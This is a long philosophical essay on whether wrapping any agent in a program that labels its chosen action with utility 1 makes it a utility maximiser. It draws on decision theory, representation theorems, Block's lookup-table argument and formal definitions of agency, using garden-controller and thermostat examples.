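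He made a better case in another exchange. A critic had objected that if utilities can rationalise any action whatever, then no action is irrational, and utility theory is about as useful as theology. Tyler said that one might as well call a universal computer useless to scientists because it can be made to predict anything. It's a fair answer as far as it goes. Nobody rejects a programming language for being able to express false theories as well as true ones. But a scientist gets her predictions from a particular program, and in the wrapper that program is A. One commenter on *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* remarked that a model isn't very useful unless it predicts better than the alternatives. The wrapped model predicts exactly as well as the unwrapped one. (Another critic compared the wrapper to a new file format that stores the same information in a few more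 bytes.)

One of two more specific benefits Tyler named was that people can compare and combine the utility functions of several agents. For example, two garden controllers might disagree about a bed, with one choosing to water it and the other to drain it. In the order water, drain, wait, their wrappers score the actions 1, 0, 0 and 0, 1, 0. The totals are 1, 1, 0, so watering and draining tie. But if each controller's real scores were 10 for its first choice, 9 for waiting and 0 for the remaining action, the totals would be 10, 10, 18. Waiting would then be an excellent compromise, but the wrappers' scores don't contain the information needed to find it.

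The other benefit was that splitting an agent into utilities and beliefs shows which part of it is fixed and which part the environment can change. Kennaway doubted that any part of a living thing is fixed. Whether or not that is right, the wrapper doesn't make the split that Tyler wanted. For example, a garden controller might learn over a season which beds drain slowly. Its wrapper's scores depend on the whole history, so everything the controller learns changes only which action scores 1. All the learning is then in the utilities, with no separate beliefs for the environment to change.

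Silas Barta, another participant in the 2009 exchange, explained why motives are informative about people but not about thermostats. Knowing what a person wants rules out most of the enormous number of things she could do. A thermostat can do only a few things, and anyone who knows how it works can already tell which it will do. Barta conceded that Tyler had helped him see that a description in terms of utilities is useful when there are many ways to reach a result and the description specifies the result. The wrapper's description specifies the action instead.

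### Utilities that come too late

Kennaway argued in 2012 that O can't use a score to choose an action if it can compute the score only after it knows the action.

This is accurate for the label-after version, whose first line runs A, and almost accurate for the score-each version. The score-each program can't give watering a 1 until it has computed that A would water, but it could sometimes give an action a 0 sooner. The garden controller never drains when the latest reading is dry, so a programmer who had studied it could write O to give draining a 0 on dry soil without running A.

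The complaint gets the timing wrong for Dewey's version, in which the designer sets the utility of every complete history before the agent takes its first step. For the garden controller, all 216 utilities could be stored in a file beforehand. Kennaway described Dewey's construction as defining O to do whatever A does and labelling the result with a 1. That description fits Tyler's recipe better than Dewey's proof, in which the utility function comes first and the copying follows from maximising it. Kennaway could fairly have said that the designer had to know what A would do in every situation to write the function, but that objection would concern where the utilities came from, regardless of when O computed them.

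### Deliberating about an act one already predicts

Philosophers have had a similar argument about whether a person can deliberate about what to do if she already has a view about what she will do. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that a decision model shouldn't contain probabilities for the acts the agent is choosing between. Isaac Levi defended much the same position under the slogan that deliberation crowds out prediction.

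One of their arguments is about betting. A common way to measure how probable someone thinks an event is to find the most she would pay for a ticket that pays out if it happens. Suppose a customer in a café values a coffee at $6 and a tea at $5, and someone offers her a ticket that pays $10 if she has tea. If she buys it for a price *p* and has tea, she ends up with 5 + 10 − *p*. If she turns it down and has coffee, she ends up with 6. So she'll buy it at any price below $9. By the usual measure, she would think it 90% likely that she would have tea, although without the ticket she would certainly have had coffee. The price depends on the payout and how much she likes each drink, so it doesn't measure what she expected to do.

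A second argument is that such probabilities would have no use. To choose between tea and coffee, she needs to know how good each would be if she had it, not how likely she is to have it. Dewey's formula likewise contains no probability for the present action. Levi also held that an option she is certain not to take isn't open to her. If she knows that coffee is best and is certain that she'll choose rationally, she must be certain that she won't have tea, so coffee would be her only option and she would have nothing to deliberate about.

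Wlodek Rabinowicz's *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002) and Alan Hájek's *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016) both reject the case against self-prediction. Their arguments seem stronger to me. The café example shows that a bet is a bad way to measure this particular probability, because offering the ticket changes what the customer will do, but she may still have had an expectation before the offer. That expectation can be useful outside betting, since a friend may want to know what to order for her if she's late. She can also be sure that she won't have tea while still being able to have it.

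But if Levi and Spohn are right, O isn't deliberating if it already has a view about its own next action. It isn't obvious that O has one. When the copy of the garden controller returns "water", O learns what A would do. To predict its own action, O would also need the information that it always does what A does, and nothing in the label-after program represents that. Even if the copy's output counts as a self-prediction, Tyler's definition of a utility maximiser doesn't mention deliberation. A conventional chess program can maximise a score whether or not it deliberates in Levi and Spohn's sense.

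If Rabinowicz and Hájek are right, knowing the action in advance doesn't by itself stop an agent from choosing it for its utility. That removes one reason for thinking that O's utilities come too late to guide its choice, but it doesn't show that they do guide it. A diner who knows from long experience that she'll order the fish can still compare it with the lamb, and her liking for the fish doesn't depend on her prediction. But O gives watering a 1 because the copy of A returned "water", and it has no other reason to prefer watering.

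A garden controller with no copy of A could give a 1 to whatever it predicted it would do itself. If it predicted watering, watering would score highest and it would water. The same would be true of draining or waiting. Whichever prediction it made would come true, and the scoring rule would not favour one over another. O avoids this problem only because A has already selected an action. This supports Kennaway's view that the selection happens in A, without relying on either side of the philosophers' debate.

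### The premise in dispute

Kennaway worded his objection as a denial of step 2, saying that O doesn't assign utilities to its actions and then choose the best. That misdescribes the program, since even the label-after version returns the action with the highest number. His real objection was that returning that action doesn't count as choosing it, because O got the numbers from a choice that the copy of A had already made.

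So Tyler and Kennaway disagree about step 1. Tyler thinks anything that assigns utilities to its possible actions and takes the action with the highest utility is a utility maximiser, wherever the utilities come from. Kennaway thinks the machine must also use the utilities to decide what to do, and that it can't be doing so if it had to decide before it could assign them.

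## Whether an agent inherits a utility function from a wrapper that behaves the same

Even if Tyler is right that O is a utility maximiser, he still has to show why behaving as O does would mean that A has a utility function.

If having a utility function depends only on behaviour, then an agent has one whenever a wrapper that behaves the same way does. This doesn't follow if having one depends on how the agent works internally.

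A thermostat with a bending metal strip stores no utilities, but its wrapper, which behaves the same way, stores a 1 and a 0 in its memory. If machines that behave alike had to be alike inside, we could also infer from the thermostat that its wrapper stores no utilities, which is false.

Economists and philosophers disagree about whether a utility function describes an agent's behaviour or something inside it.

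### Utility as a summary of choices

The traditional view in economics is that a utility function only summarises choices. If the traveller takes Cardiff when she could have had Bangkok, an economist gives Cardiff the higher number, which means only that she chooses Cardiff over Bangkok. Economists call this approach *revealed preference*, and philosophers call it a behaviourist reading of utility.

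Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, defended a strict form of it. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, find three claims in their work:

- Economists should test their theories only against people's choices.
- Two theories that imply the same choices are the same theory.
- A theory should ideally describe people as maximising some function.

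If theories that imply the same behaviour are the same theory, Tyler would be right. "The thermostat turns the heating on below 20°C" and "the thermostat maximises the utilities that its wrapper assigns" imply the same behaviour, so they would be two wordings of one theory, and Kennaway could object only to the wording.

Tyler would gain little from winning this way, because the wrapper would be unnecessary. As Kennaway had pointed out, anyone can score an agent's actions 1 and 0 directly, without building O. An economist who accepts the claim can also write down many other utility functions for A. For the thermostat, scores of 7 and 3 would work as well as 1 and 0. In an ordinary heated room, so would a score that falls by one for each degree away from 20°C. All of these functions can summarise the thermostat's choices, though it would be strange to find them all inside it.

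The view also doesn't support conclusions about A's internal workings, as its own defenders recognise. In a passage quoted by Econlib (2006), an economics website, Gul and Pesendorfer imagine that drug addicts' purchases pass a standard consistency test for revealed preference, which would mean the addicts maximise some utility function. Gul and Pesendorfer ask whether it would follow that addicts' brains have no separate functions, and they plainly expect the answer to be no. By the same reasoning, a thermostat that maximises some utility function could still consist of a strip of metal and a switch.

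Some economists doubt that economics itself keeps to these rules. In *How mindless is standard economics really?*, Schipper (2009) argues that standard economics has content that no general procedure for observing choices could reveal.

### Utility as a state of the agent

The rival view, mentalism, is that utilities measure something real in the agent, roughly how much it wants each outcome, and that these wants help explain what it does. Dietrich and List defend this view for economics. They object that Gul and Pesendorfer confuse the evidence for a theory with what the theory is about. Archaeologists have only pots and ruins as evidence, but their theories are about how people lived. Likewise, economists could use only choices as evidence and still have theories about what people want.

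Dietrich and List borrow an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A dinner guest who normally likes big apples is offered a large, a medium and a small one, and takes the medium one out of politeness. When the large apple isn't there, she takes the small one. No ranking of the three apples fits both choices, because she takes medium over small in one case and small over medium in the other. She might be following a rule against taking the biggest, hoping for her host's approval, or using a complicated ranking of apples together with the alternatives on offer. We can't tell which from her choices alone, but Dietrich and List think one of these explanations can still be correct, and that other evidence, such as what she says about her choices, could help identify it.

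A wrapper around the guest would assign a utility of 1 to the medium apple in one case and to the small apple in the other. These utilities fit her choices perfectly, but we can't tell from them whether she was being polite or seeking approval. If she inherited a motive from every machine that behaved as she does, she would have all the motives on the list at once, since an engineer could build a machine for each.

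Dietrich and List also argue for mentalism directly. The best theories of human choice refer to beliefs and desires. Scientists accept that electrons exist because the best theories in physics refer to them, and economics is a science like any other. So economists should accept that beliefs and desires exist, unless they have a special reason to doubt the theories. The step from a function in a theory to a state in a person is rather quick, since navigators' theories refer to lines of longitude, which aren't physical lines in the sea. But even if the argument succeeds for people, it doesn't help Tyler with the thermostat, because the best theory of a thermostat refers to a strip and a switch. To use the argument for A, he would have to show that the best theory of A refers to utilities, and the existence of O doesn't show that.

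Another objection to the behaviourist reading is that it leaves utilities unable to explain choices. Buchak (2009) describes José Luis Bermúdez's version of this objection in a review of his book *Decision Theory and Rationality*. If choices define preferences, and utilities only measure preferences, then the theory can't identify what causes an agent's choices. "She took Cardiff because it has the higher utility for her" would mean only that she took Cardiff because that is what she takes. Bermúdez adds that such a theory has limited use for prediction, and that an agent can't use it to decide what to do in a new situation. He concludes that decision theory can't successfully guide, assess or explain choices under any reading. Buchak doubts that conclusion, but the objection to Tyler needs only a much weaker claim.

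Okasha prefers the mentalist reading for describing how agents choose, but argues that the behaviourist one is indispensable for saying how they ought to choose. "A has a utility function" is a description, so his view would count against letting A's behaviour settle whether it is true. Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, disagrees with most philosophers and argues that even people who want to explain choices psychologically should read the preferences in decision theory's models behaviourally. The dispute about human beings is therefore still open. But neither side gives Tyler everything he wants, since the behaviourists who would grant that A has a utility function don't mean that A contains anything.

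### What a representation theorem doesn't establish

Tyler could try to strengthen his step with von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem by arguing that an agent whose preferences fit the representation really is a maximiser.

Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that an agent isn't a utility maximiser just because it can be represented as one. They point out that a bank machine can be represented as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, but it isn't human. In their longer example, Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy, Moriarty, but leaves his preferences, meaning his dispositions to act, unchanged. He now believes that a certain course of action would put Irene Adler in danger, and he wants her in danger, but he still acts to keep her safe. His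 preferences obey the axioms as well as before, so the theorem assigns him the same utilities, even though they no longer describe what he wants.

One might object that nobody could be in such a state, because wanting something partly means being disposed to bring it about. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this objection adds an assumption connecting desires to preferences that the theorem doesn't provide, and they ask where such an assumption could come from.

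It could be an empirical claim about people, but they argue that the evidence is against this, because people often seem to act against their own utilities. Many shoppers will drive across town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill, but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. Or it could be a definition, so that "utility" means whatever number the theorem assigns. Then no evidence can refute it, but nobody has reason to think that utilities in this new sense are what people had in mind when they talked about wants. Advising anyone with utilities to maximise them would also be pointless, because she would be doing so by definition.

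Tyler's step also depends on whether "A has a utility function" is an empirical claim or true by definition. If it is an empirical claim that A contains something like O's utilities, it is false of the metal-strip thermostat. If Tyler defines it as "A behaves as some utility maximiser does", it is true of every A that someone can wrap, and we learn nothing else about A from it.

A new definition can still be worth adopting if it serves the old notion's purposes better. Meacham and Weisberg use the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's tests, under which the new notion should be simple, precise, fruitful, and similar enough to the old one to apply to most of the same cases and play the same roles. Tyler's notion is simple and precise, but it isn't very similar to the old one. When a dieter gives in and eats the cake, people ordinarily say that she acted against what she most wanted. Her wrapper gives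 eating the cake a 1 because she chose it, so in Tyler's sense nobody could ever act against what they most want.

### Rival descriptions of the same preferences

Another difficulty is that different representations can fit the same preferences. Lyle Zynda gave the best-known example in 2000, and it concerns beliefs.

Suppose a farmer is deciding whether to sow today. For her, sowing has a utility of 10 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry, and waiting has a utility of 4 either way. She gives rain a probability of 0.3. The expected utility is then 3 for sowing and 4 for waiting, so she waits.

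Zynda multiplies each probability by 9 and adds 1, so a 0.3 probability of rain becomes a degree of belief of 3.7, and a 0.7 probability of dry weather becomes 7.3. These aren't probabilities, so they need a different rule: multiply each utility by its degree of belief, subtract the utility from the product, and add up the results.

Sowing: (3.7 × 10 − 10) + (7.3 × 0 − 0) = 27

Waiting: (3.7 × 4 − 4) + (7.3 × 4 − 4) = 36

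The results are nine times the expected utilities, and the same holds for any other choice she might face. The farmer's preferences therefore fit both descriptions equally well, so we can't infer from them that her degrees of belief are probabilities.

A draft paper, *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, argues that Zynda's example is weaker than it looks, because its two descriptions may differ only in notation. Someone could record lengths of 2 and 3 metres as 10² and 10³, and multiply instead of adding when she laid the objects end to end, without disagreeing with anyone about the objects. The draft treats Zynda's two descriptions the same way, which seems right.

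But the draft also discusses rival descriptions that differ in substance. Suppose the farmer thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely, and the weather affects how much she cares about results. Every outcome has 0.6 times its original utility in rain and 1.4 times in dry weather. Sowing is then worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 0 = 3, and waiting is worth 0.5 × 2.4 + 0.5 × 5.6 = 4. Again, all her preferences stay the same. In the original description she expects dry weather, whereas in this one she thinks either is equally likely but cares more about her field when it is dry. Those are different states of mind, and someone could find out which she was in by asking what weather she expected.

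In this example, the theorist knows the farmer's preferences between all possible gambles and still can't infer her beliefs and desires from them. Someone who knows only A's agent function has much less information. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, similarly points out that representation theorems give no indication that the probabilities they construct must match the agent's real degrees of belief.

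### A machine that converses from a table

A behaviourist could answer that these examples rely on too little behaviour. Perhaps two agents that would behave alike in every possible situation must be alike in every way that matters. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) tests this idea on intelligence.

Block begins with the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person for a fixed time and tries to tell which is which. Judges can be gullible, so he replaces the test with a stricter standard, under which an intelligent machine must be able to reply sensibly to anything anyone might type, whether or not anyone does.

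He then describes a machine that meets this standard for conversations of, say, an hour. A typist can press only so many keys in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite. Programmers would write out and store every conversation in which one side's replies are sensible. When the judge types a message, the machine would search for a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far, and send the next line. The store would be far too large to build, but Block only needs the machine to be possible in principle. The machine would reply sensibly to a question about grief or geometry without working out anything about either. Block concludes that it isn't intelligent, and that the intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers.

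If he is right, a table of an intelligent person's replies doesn't inherit her intelligence, even if it would reply as she would to every message. There would be no more reason to think it inherits her desires.

In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), Hanoch Ben-Yami rejects Block's argument. He agrees that the machine lacks intelligence, but argues that this is because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. If he is right, Block's example doesn't refute a behaviourist account of intelligence. Tyler's step would still fail if "has a utility function" means that A stores or computes utilities, because a table of chess moves contains no scores under any theory of intelligence. Block's example matters more to someone who thinks that having a utility function means having desires.

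Block doesn't require every intelligent being to work as humans do. He imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and enjoy our films, but whose psychology rests on different mechanisms. He thinks it would be chauvinism to deny that they were intelligent. A mentalist can likewise accept that utilities take different forms. A might keep a list of them, or it might be a neural network whose connections do the same job without a list. To find out, an investigator would have to study A, because she would learn nothing relevant from O.

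### The wrapper's preferences and the agent's

O passes one test that many agents fail. In the whole-history version, its preferences obey all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

Any gamble over the garden controller's 216 complete histories has some probability *m* of producing one of the eight in which every action matches A's. Those eight have a utility of 1 and the others have 0, so the gamble's expected utility is *m*. O therefore prefers the gamble with the higher probability of acting as A would throughout.

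- Completeness: for any two gambles, one has a higher *m* or they are equal.
- Transitivity: if B's *m* is at least as high as A's, and C's is at least as high as B's, then C's is at least as high as A's.
- Continuity: suppose three gambles have *m* equal to 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. A 62.5% chance of the best and a 37.5% chance of the worst gives 0.625 × 0.9 + 0.375 × 0.1 = 0.6, exactly as good as the one in between.
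- Independence: mix the gambles at 0.6 and 0.9 half and half with one at 0.2. The results are 0.4 and 0.55, in the same order as before, because the mixing halves both numbers and adds 0.1 to each.

O also meets a stricter standard, which requires that an algorithm can calculate the utility function. Lopez-Wild, in *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem*, asks when one can represent an agent as maximising such a function. An algorithm can calculate O's utility function whenever A's program finishes on every history, because it can run A at each step and check whether the action matches A's.

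None of this applies to A. The garden controller can't compare two gambles over histories, so it neither obeys nor breaks the axioms. One could stipulate that it prefers gambles with a higher *m*, but its behaviour doesn't show that it has this ranking rather than another, or that it has one at all. A utility function that counts the matching steps also leads to A's actions, as long as there are no slips to avoid. That function ranks a history with two matches above a history with none, while the all-or-nothing function ranks them equally.

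If A does have preferences, they may conflict with O's. Suppose A is a gardener who loves her plants. One summer, she trips on her way to the tap and misses a watering, and the plants thrive anyway. Another summer, she does everything exactly as she chooses to, but slugs eat all the plants. She would much prefer the first summer, but her wrapper assigns it a utility of 0 and the second a utility of 1.

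A can violate an axiom that O satisfies. Someone who makes Allais's two choices violates independence in her preferences between gambles over money, but her wrapper's preferences between gambles over histories satisfy it. If she inherited the wrapper's preferences, an engineer could make her choices over money consistent with independence by building a machine that copied those choices.

### Restating a moral theory

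Moral philosophers make a similar argument about consequentialism, the view that the right act is whichever one has the best outcome. Consequentialism can agree with a theory that forbids lying whatever the results, though the two seem to conflict. Suppose we count the lie itself as part of the outcome, and rank every outcome in which a person lies below every outcome she could have brought about by telling the truth. The act with the best outcome is then never a lie.

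James Dreier argued in 1993 that one can quite generally restate moral theories as consequentialist ones by ranking the outcome of the required act highest. Some theories need a different ranking for each person. If Ann may not lie even to prevent Ben and Carol from lying, her ranking must put her one lie below their two, while Ben's ranking must put his own lie at the bottom. Campbell Brown replied in 2011 that consequentialism isn't empty, because some theories can't be restated this way once consequentialism is defined precisely enough. One such definition would require a single ranking for everyone, which the theory about Ann and Ben couldn't satisfy.

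Even where the restatement succeeds, the two theories can differ over *why* an act is wrong. A follower of Kant might say that lying is wrong because it treats the listener as a mere tool. In the restated theory, lying is wrong because it leads to a worse outcome. But that outcome is worse only because it contains a lie, and whoever restated the theory ranked it low because the original theory forbade lying. Reproducing the Kantian's verdicts this way doesn't show that the Kantian was a consequentialist.

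Some philosophers, including Douglas Portmore, think that restated theories can explain more than the originals, because they preserve the attractive idea that it is never wrong to do what is best. They could be right if there were independent reasons for the ranking. Tyler would likewise need a reason to give watering the highest utility for A, other than the fact that A waters. A gardener's love of her plants is such a reason, but it doesn't come from her wrapper.

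### The case for the as-if view

The best defence of Tyler's step is that utilities were never supposed to be inside the agent. In 1948 the economists Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage wrote, in a passage that Lopez-Wild quotes, that "individuals behave as if they calculated and compared expected utility". They held that the only test of this hypothesis is whether it predicts people's decisions accurately enough, so it doesn't matter whether people calculate anything. The philosopher James Joyce goes further and says that no sensible person should propose expected utility maximisation as a procedure for making decisions. He thinks it is enough that someone who knew an agent's preferences could represent those preferences as maximising expected utility.

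The as-if theorist can add that people describe other machines this way. A slide rule multiplies by adding lengths, and an electronic calculator multiplies by switching currents. People don't say that the slide rule only behaves as if it multiplied. If multiplying just means producing the right outputs from the inputs, maximising could too. A and O would then both really be maximisers, and the numbers in O's memory would be a detail of its construction.

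Ignoring internal details can also improve an explanation. Dietrich and List ask how to explain why a cat turns up in the kitchen when its owner is preparing food. An account of its nerve cells would be too long to be useful. "It wants food and believes there is food in the kitchen" is short, and it also suggests where the cat will go if it smells food in the living room. Dietrich and List think the cat's desires are real, but an as-if theorist can accept the explanation without agreeing that they are. Dekel and Lipman say in *How (Not) to Do Decision Theory* (2010) that economic theory should provide understanding as well as predictions, and the short explanation of the cat's behaviour provides both.

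This is a good defence of as-if descriptions, and it makes Tyler's inference valid. If a maximiser is anything that behaves as though it were maximising some function, then A is one whenever O is. But the comparison with the slide rule fails when we ask which function A maximises. A slide rule displays the product, so a user can check that it multiplies and doesn't divide, whereas A displays only an action, and many utility functions are highest at that action. So A's behaviour shows at most that its actions maximise some function, which was already true before anyone built O.

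## Whether the wrapper's utilities cause its choice

Kennaway compared the wrapper's labelling to a cog that drives nothing. A programmer can test this by pausing the program O halfway. Suppose the garden controller's soil is dry, and the label-after version has just written 1 beside *water* and 0 beside *drain* and *wait*. She changes the 0 beside *drain* to 2 and lets the program continue. The machine drains the bed, so the numbers do affect what it does.

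But Kennaway was also right that the programmer could throw the numbers away and get the same behaviour. "The utilities play no part" can mean several things, and each calls for a different experiment:

- Edit test: if someone changes a utility by hand, does the action change?
- Deletion test: if someone removes the step that assigns utilities, does the behaviour change?
- Origin test: does anything other than the choice itself determine the utilities?
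- Swap test: if someone puts in a different utility function, does the same machinery pursue it?
- Adaptation test: if actions start to have different consequences, does the system change what it does?

The *wetness planner* is a useful comparison because almost everyone would call it a utility maximiser. It has the same code as the whole-history version except for its utility function, which gives a history one point for each wet reading.

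### Editing and deleting the utilities

The score-each version responds to an edit just as the label-after version does. In the whole-history version, the programmer has to edit the utility of a complete history. Suppose she raises the utility of one that begins with draining from 0. If the planner expects dry and wet readings to be equally likely after every action, it has a one-in-eight chance of getting that history's three readings, even if it takes every action in the history. Draining first then has an expected utility of one-eighth of the new number, while waiting still has an expected utility of 1, so the planner drains only if the new number is above 8. This version passes the edit test, but small edits don't change its choice, and its probabilities, which made no difference before, now affect how large the edit has to be.

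For the deletion test, the programmer removes the lines that write utilities and sends A's action straight to the output. The label-after version behaves as before, and so does the score-each version, because it already runs A on every pass through its loop. In the whole-history version, A's program runs only inside the utility function, so deleting that function also deletes A, and every action ties.

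So the label-after version passes the edit test and fails the deletion test. Both results can hold because O's labels are a real link in the causal chain, but they pass along a decision that the copy of A has already made. They are like the slip a waiter takes to the kitchen, which affects what the cook makes even though the customer chose the dish. If someone alters the slip, the cook makes a different dish, but if the customer calls the order through the hatch instead, the cook makes the same dish as before.

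A program can fail the deletion test even when its scores cause its choices. An engineer might give a chess program a backup table of its own moves, to use whenever its scores are missing. Deleting the scores would then change nothing, although they select every move while they are there. In the label-after version, however, A's action comes first, and the wrapper computes the scores from it. That order is a better reason to agree with Kennaway than the fact that deleting the scores changes nothing.

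### Where the utilities come from

The label-after and score-each versions both fail the origin test. Once the copy of A has returned "water", nothing about the soil, the plants or the weather can change which action gets a utility of 1.

The whole-history version partly passes. Its utilities don't depend on O's choices, but A's agent function determines all of them. In the wetness planner, the utility of a history depends on how wet the soil was, regardless of what any other agent would have done.

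Machines are often built to score the available actions and take the one with the highest score. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) analyses actor-critic, a common reinforcement learning design in which a "critic" predicts the reward for each action and an "actor" picks an action. The paper models the actor as having one objective, the critic's number for the action it takes. The actor is therefore much like the wrapper's last line, which takes the action with the highest label.

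Few people would say that the critic's numbers have no effect on the actor's choices, because the critic keeps correcting them to reduce the squared difference between the predicted and the actual reward. If watering starts to kill the plants, the reward falls, the critic lowers its number for watering, and the actor stops watering. Nothing corrects the wrapper's labels in this way, and its 1 can be wrong only about what A would do.

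### Swapping in another utility function

A programmer can't give the label-after version a different utility function without replacing all of its code except the last line. The earlier lines assign a 1 to A's action, and the last line only finds the largest number in a list.

In the score-each version, the programmer can replace the check "would A take this action?" with any function that scores an action given the history, such as the probability that the soil will be wet afterwards. The loop then waters dry soil because watering makes it wet. This gives some support to the view that it matters that the program scores every action before choosing. But the loop's ability to use other utilities doesn't change where the original ones came from.

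The whole-history version passes easily. The programmer can turn it into the wetness planner by replacing only its utility function with the number of wet readings, because everything specific to A was in that function and the rest was a general-purpose planner. If the soil turns out wet with probability 0.9 after watering, 0.2 after waiting and 0.05 after draining, the new planner will water on all three steps, and the expected number of wet readings is 2.7.

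Many game-playing programs separate scoring from search in this way. If a programmer reverses the sign of a chess program's scores, the same search will pick moves that lead to its own king being checkmated. People wrote much of the scoring function for IBM's Deep Blue by hand, while AlphaGo's search used a network that had learned to estimate the chance of winning. Outside board games, it is much harder to write a function that gives a sensible score to any situation a planner might consider, so engineers often train one on examples. A planner that searches widely may then choose a strange plan that scores well only because the trained function's score for it is wrong. This fault is serious, but it is also good evidence that the scores determine which plan is chosen, because the planner follows them even when they are wrong.

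Many other machines have no such part. An engineer can't replace the utility function in a metal-strip thermostat, although she can move the set point.

### Changing what the actions do

Suppose a gardener connects the hoses the wrong way round, so that watering dries the bed and draining wets it. When the soil is dry, the inner agent, A, still waters, and the bed gets drier. The label-after and score-each versions do the same. If A could learn, these two versions would change their behaviour when A did, and only because A did.

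The wetness planner switches to draining as soon as someone updates its probabilities. The whole-history version still waters dry soil after the same update, because its utilities depend on matching A's actions, and the hoses don't affect whether it matches them.

The whole-history version does respond to one kind of fault. Suppose the hoses work but the controller's wires are crossed, so that the command "water" makes it drain and "drain" makes it water. If the history records what the controller did, and the planner's probabilities include the fault, then on dry soil the planner commands "drain" so that the controller will water, as A would. The label-after version commands "water" and drains a dry bed. So the whole-history version adapts only to changes that affect whether its actions match A's.

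| Test | Label-after | Score-each | Whole-history | Wetness planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit: does the action change? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the edit is large enough | Yes, if the edit is large enough |
| Deletion: does the behaviour change? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Origin: does anything besides the choice determine the utilities? | No | No | Not O's choice, but A's agent function | Yes, the soil |
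| Swap: does the machinery pursue a new function? | No, only its last line is reusable | Yes, if the function scores single actions | Yes | Yes |
| Adaptation: does it respond to new consequences? | Only if A does | Only if A does | Only if they affect matching A | Yes, with updated probabilities |

Tyler's definition of a utility maximiser requires little more than passing the edit test, which every version does. Kennaway's objection is in line with the deletion and origin tests, and it is right about Tyler's recipe. It is much weaker against Dewey's construction, where the utilities do select the action, though what they reward is odd.

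### Agents as systems that adapt

Kenton and colleagues formally define an agent using something like the adaptation test. Roughly, they count a system as an agent if it would change its policy when the effects of its actions changed.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it chooses left, its chance is 0.3. An experimenter then puts the cheese mostly on the left and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. If the mouse is an agent, it switches to left. It also switches if the cheese stays mostly on the right but the floor becomes so icy that the mouse usually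 slides the wrong way, because choosing left then makes it more likely to end up on the right.

Experiments like these can show what the mouse is after without anyone finding numbers inside it. If the experimenter hands out the cheese at random, wherever the mouse ends up, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice. This shows that the mouse's position mattered only as a means to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues count a variable as a utility if the system responds to changes in how that variable comes about, even after the experimenter has cut off the variable's own effects. The system must also stop responding once its actions have no effects. They prove that their procedure correctly identifies decisions and utilities under certain assumptions, including that agents always choose optimally and that the experimenter can alter every variable in the model.

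A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent on this definition, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. An existing thermostat isn't an agent either, because it won't adapt if someone replaces the heater with a cooler. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent.

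The definition classifies a label-after wrapper O the same way as the agent A inside it, whether A is a thermostat or an animal that learns. The utilities in O's memory therefore don't affect the result.

In the comments on *discovering agents*, a LessWrong post that announced the paper, one reader asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. The research team replied that evolution would have given people a different reflex in a different environment. On this view, the reflex inherits its agency from evolution, much as a thermostat inherits its agency from its designers. The team contrasted this with "proper agents", such as people, who can adapt to a new environment without evolving again. By that standard, a wrapped thermostat inherits all its agency from the thermostat, which inherits it from its designers.

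Another commenter, Roman Leventov, objected that if nobody can alter a system's decision rule and can only watch its decisions, the modeller may have imagined the rule in the model. This is a problem for studying people and animals, but less of one for O, because a programmer can change any line of its code.

The verdict also depends on which variables the modeller includes, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. If a model of a gardener includes soil moisture but not her plants' health, the procedure will classify moisture as one of her utilities.

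*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) starts with a candidate utility function and asks whether a system responds rationally to it in every context, meaning however the rest of the world works. If it does, the system is an agent relative to that function. The paper points out that everything is an agent relative to a constant function. If every outcome is worth 5, a rock that lies still is doing as well as it can. So if any utility function is allowed, anything can count as an agent. Describing the rock this way leads to no false predictions, but it doesn't lead to informative ones either. The paper calls an agent *non-trivial* only if its policy differs between at least two contexts.

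The wrapper's function isn't constant, since it ranks watering above draining on dry soil. But A's policy is the best one under that function whichever way round the hoses are. So for the garden controller, which doesn't learn, O is an agent in this sense, but a trivial one. The wetness planner is non-trivial because its policy changes with the hoses. The whole-history version also becomes non-trivial if the model includes the wiring between its commands and its actions.

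In their framework a utility is a function of things in the world and isn't itself a cause. If one agent wants as many bicycles as possible and another wants as few as possible, nobody can change the first agent's utility while holding the second's fixed, because the number of bicycles determines both. Similarly, the 1s and 0s that an observer might assign to an unwrapped thermostat's actions follow from what the thermostat does, so nobody can edit them independently of those actions. O's utilities pass the edit test because O stores them as separate numbers.

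Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, add a requirement about the inside of the system. For functional agency, they say, a system must generate actions towards an objective, represent how actions relate to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. They say the thermostat has simple reactions but doesn't model outcomes or adapt. A robotic gripper can meet all three conditions, since it can adjust its grip when a finger becomes less responsive. The last two conditions need to be separate because a system can represent outcomes without adapting. The whole-history planner stores a probability for each reading after each action, but it behaves the same when the hoses are reversed.

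### Looking for goals inside language models

A programmer can find O's utilities by reading its code, but a language model has no list of utilities to read. Researchers instead look for patterns in its *activations*, the numbers the network computes as it processes text, and then try something like the edit test.

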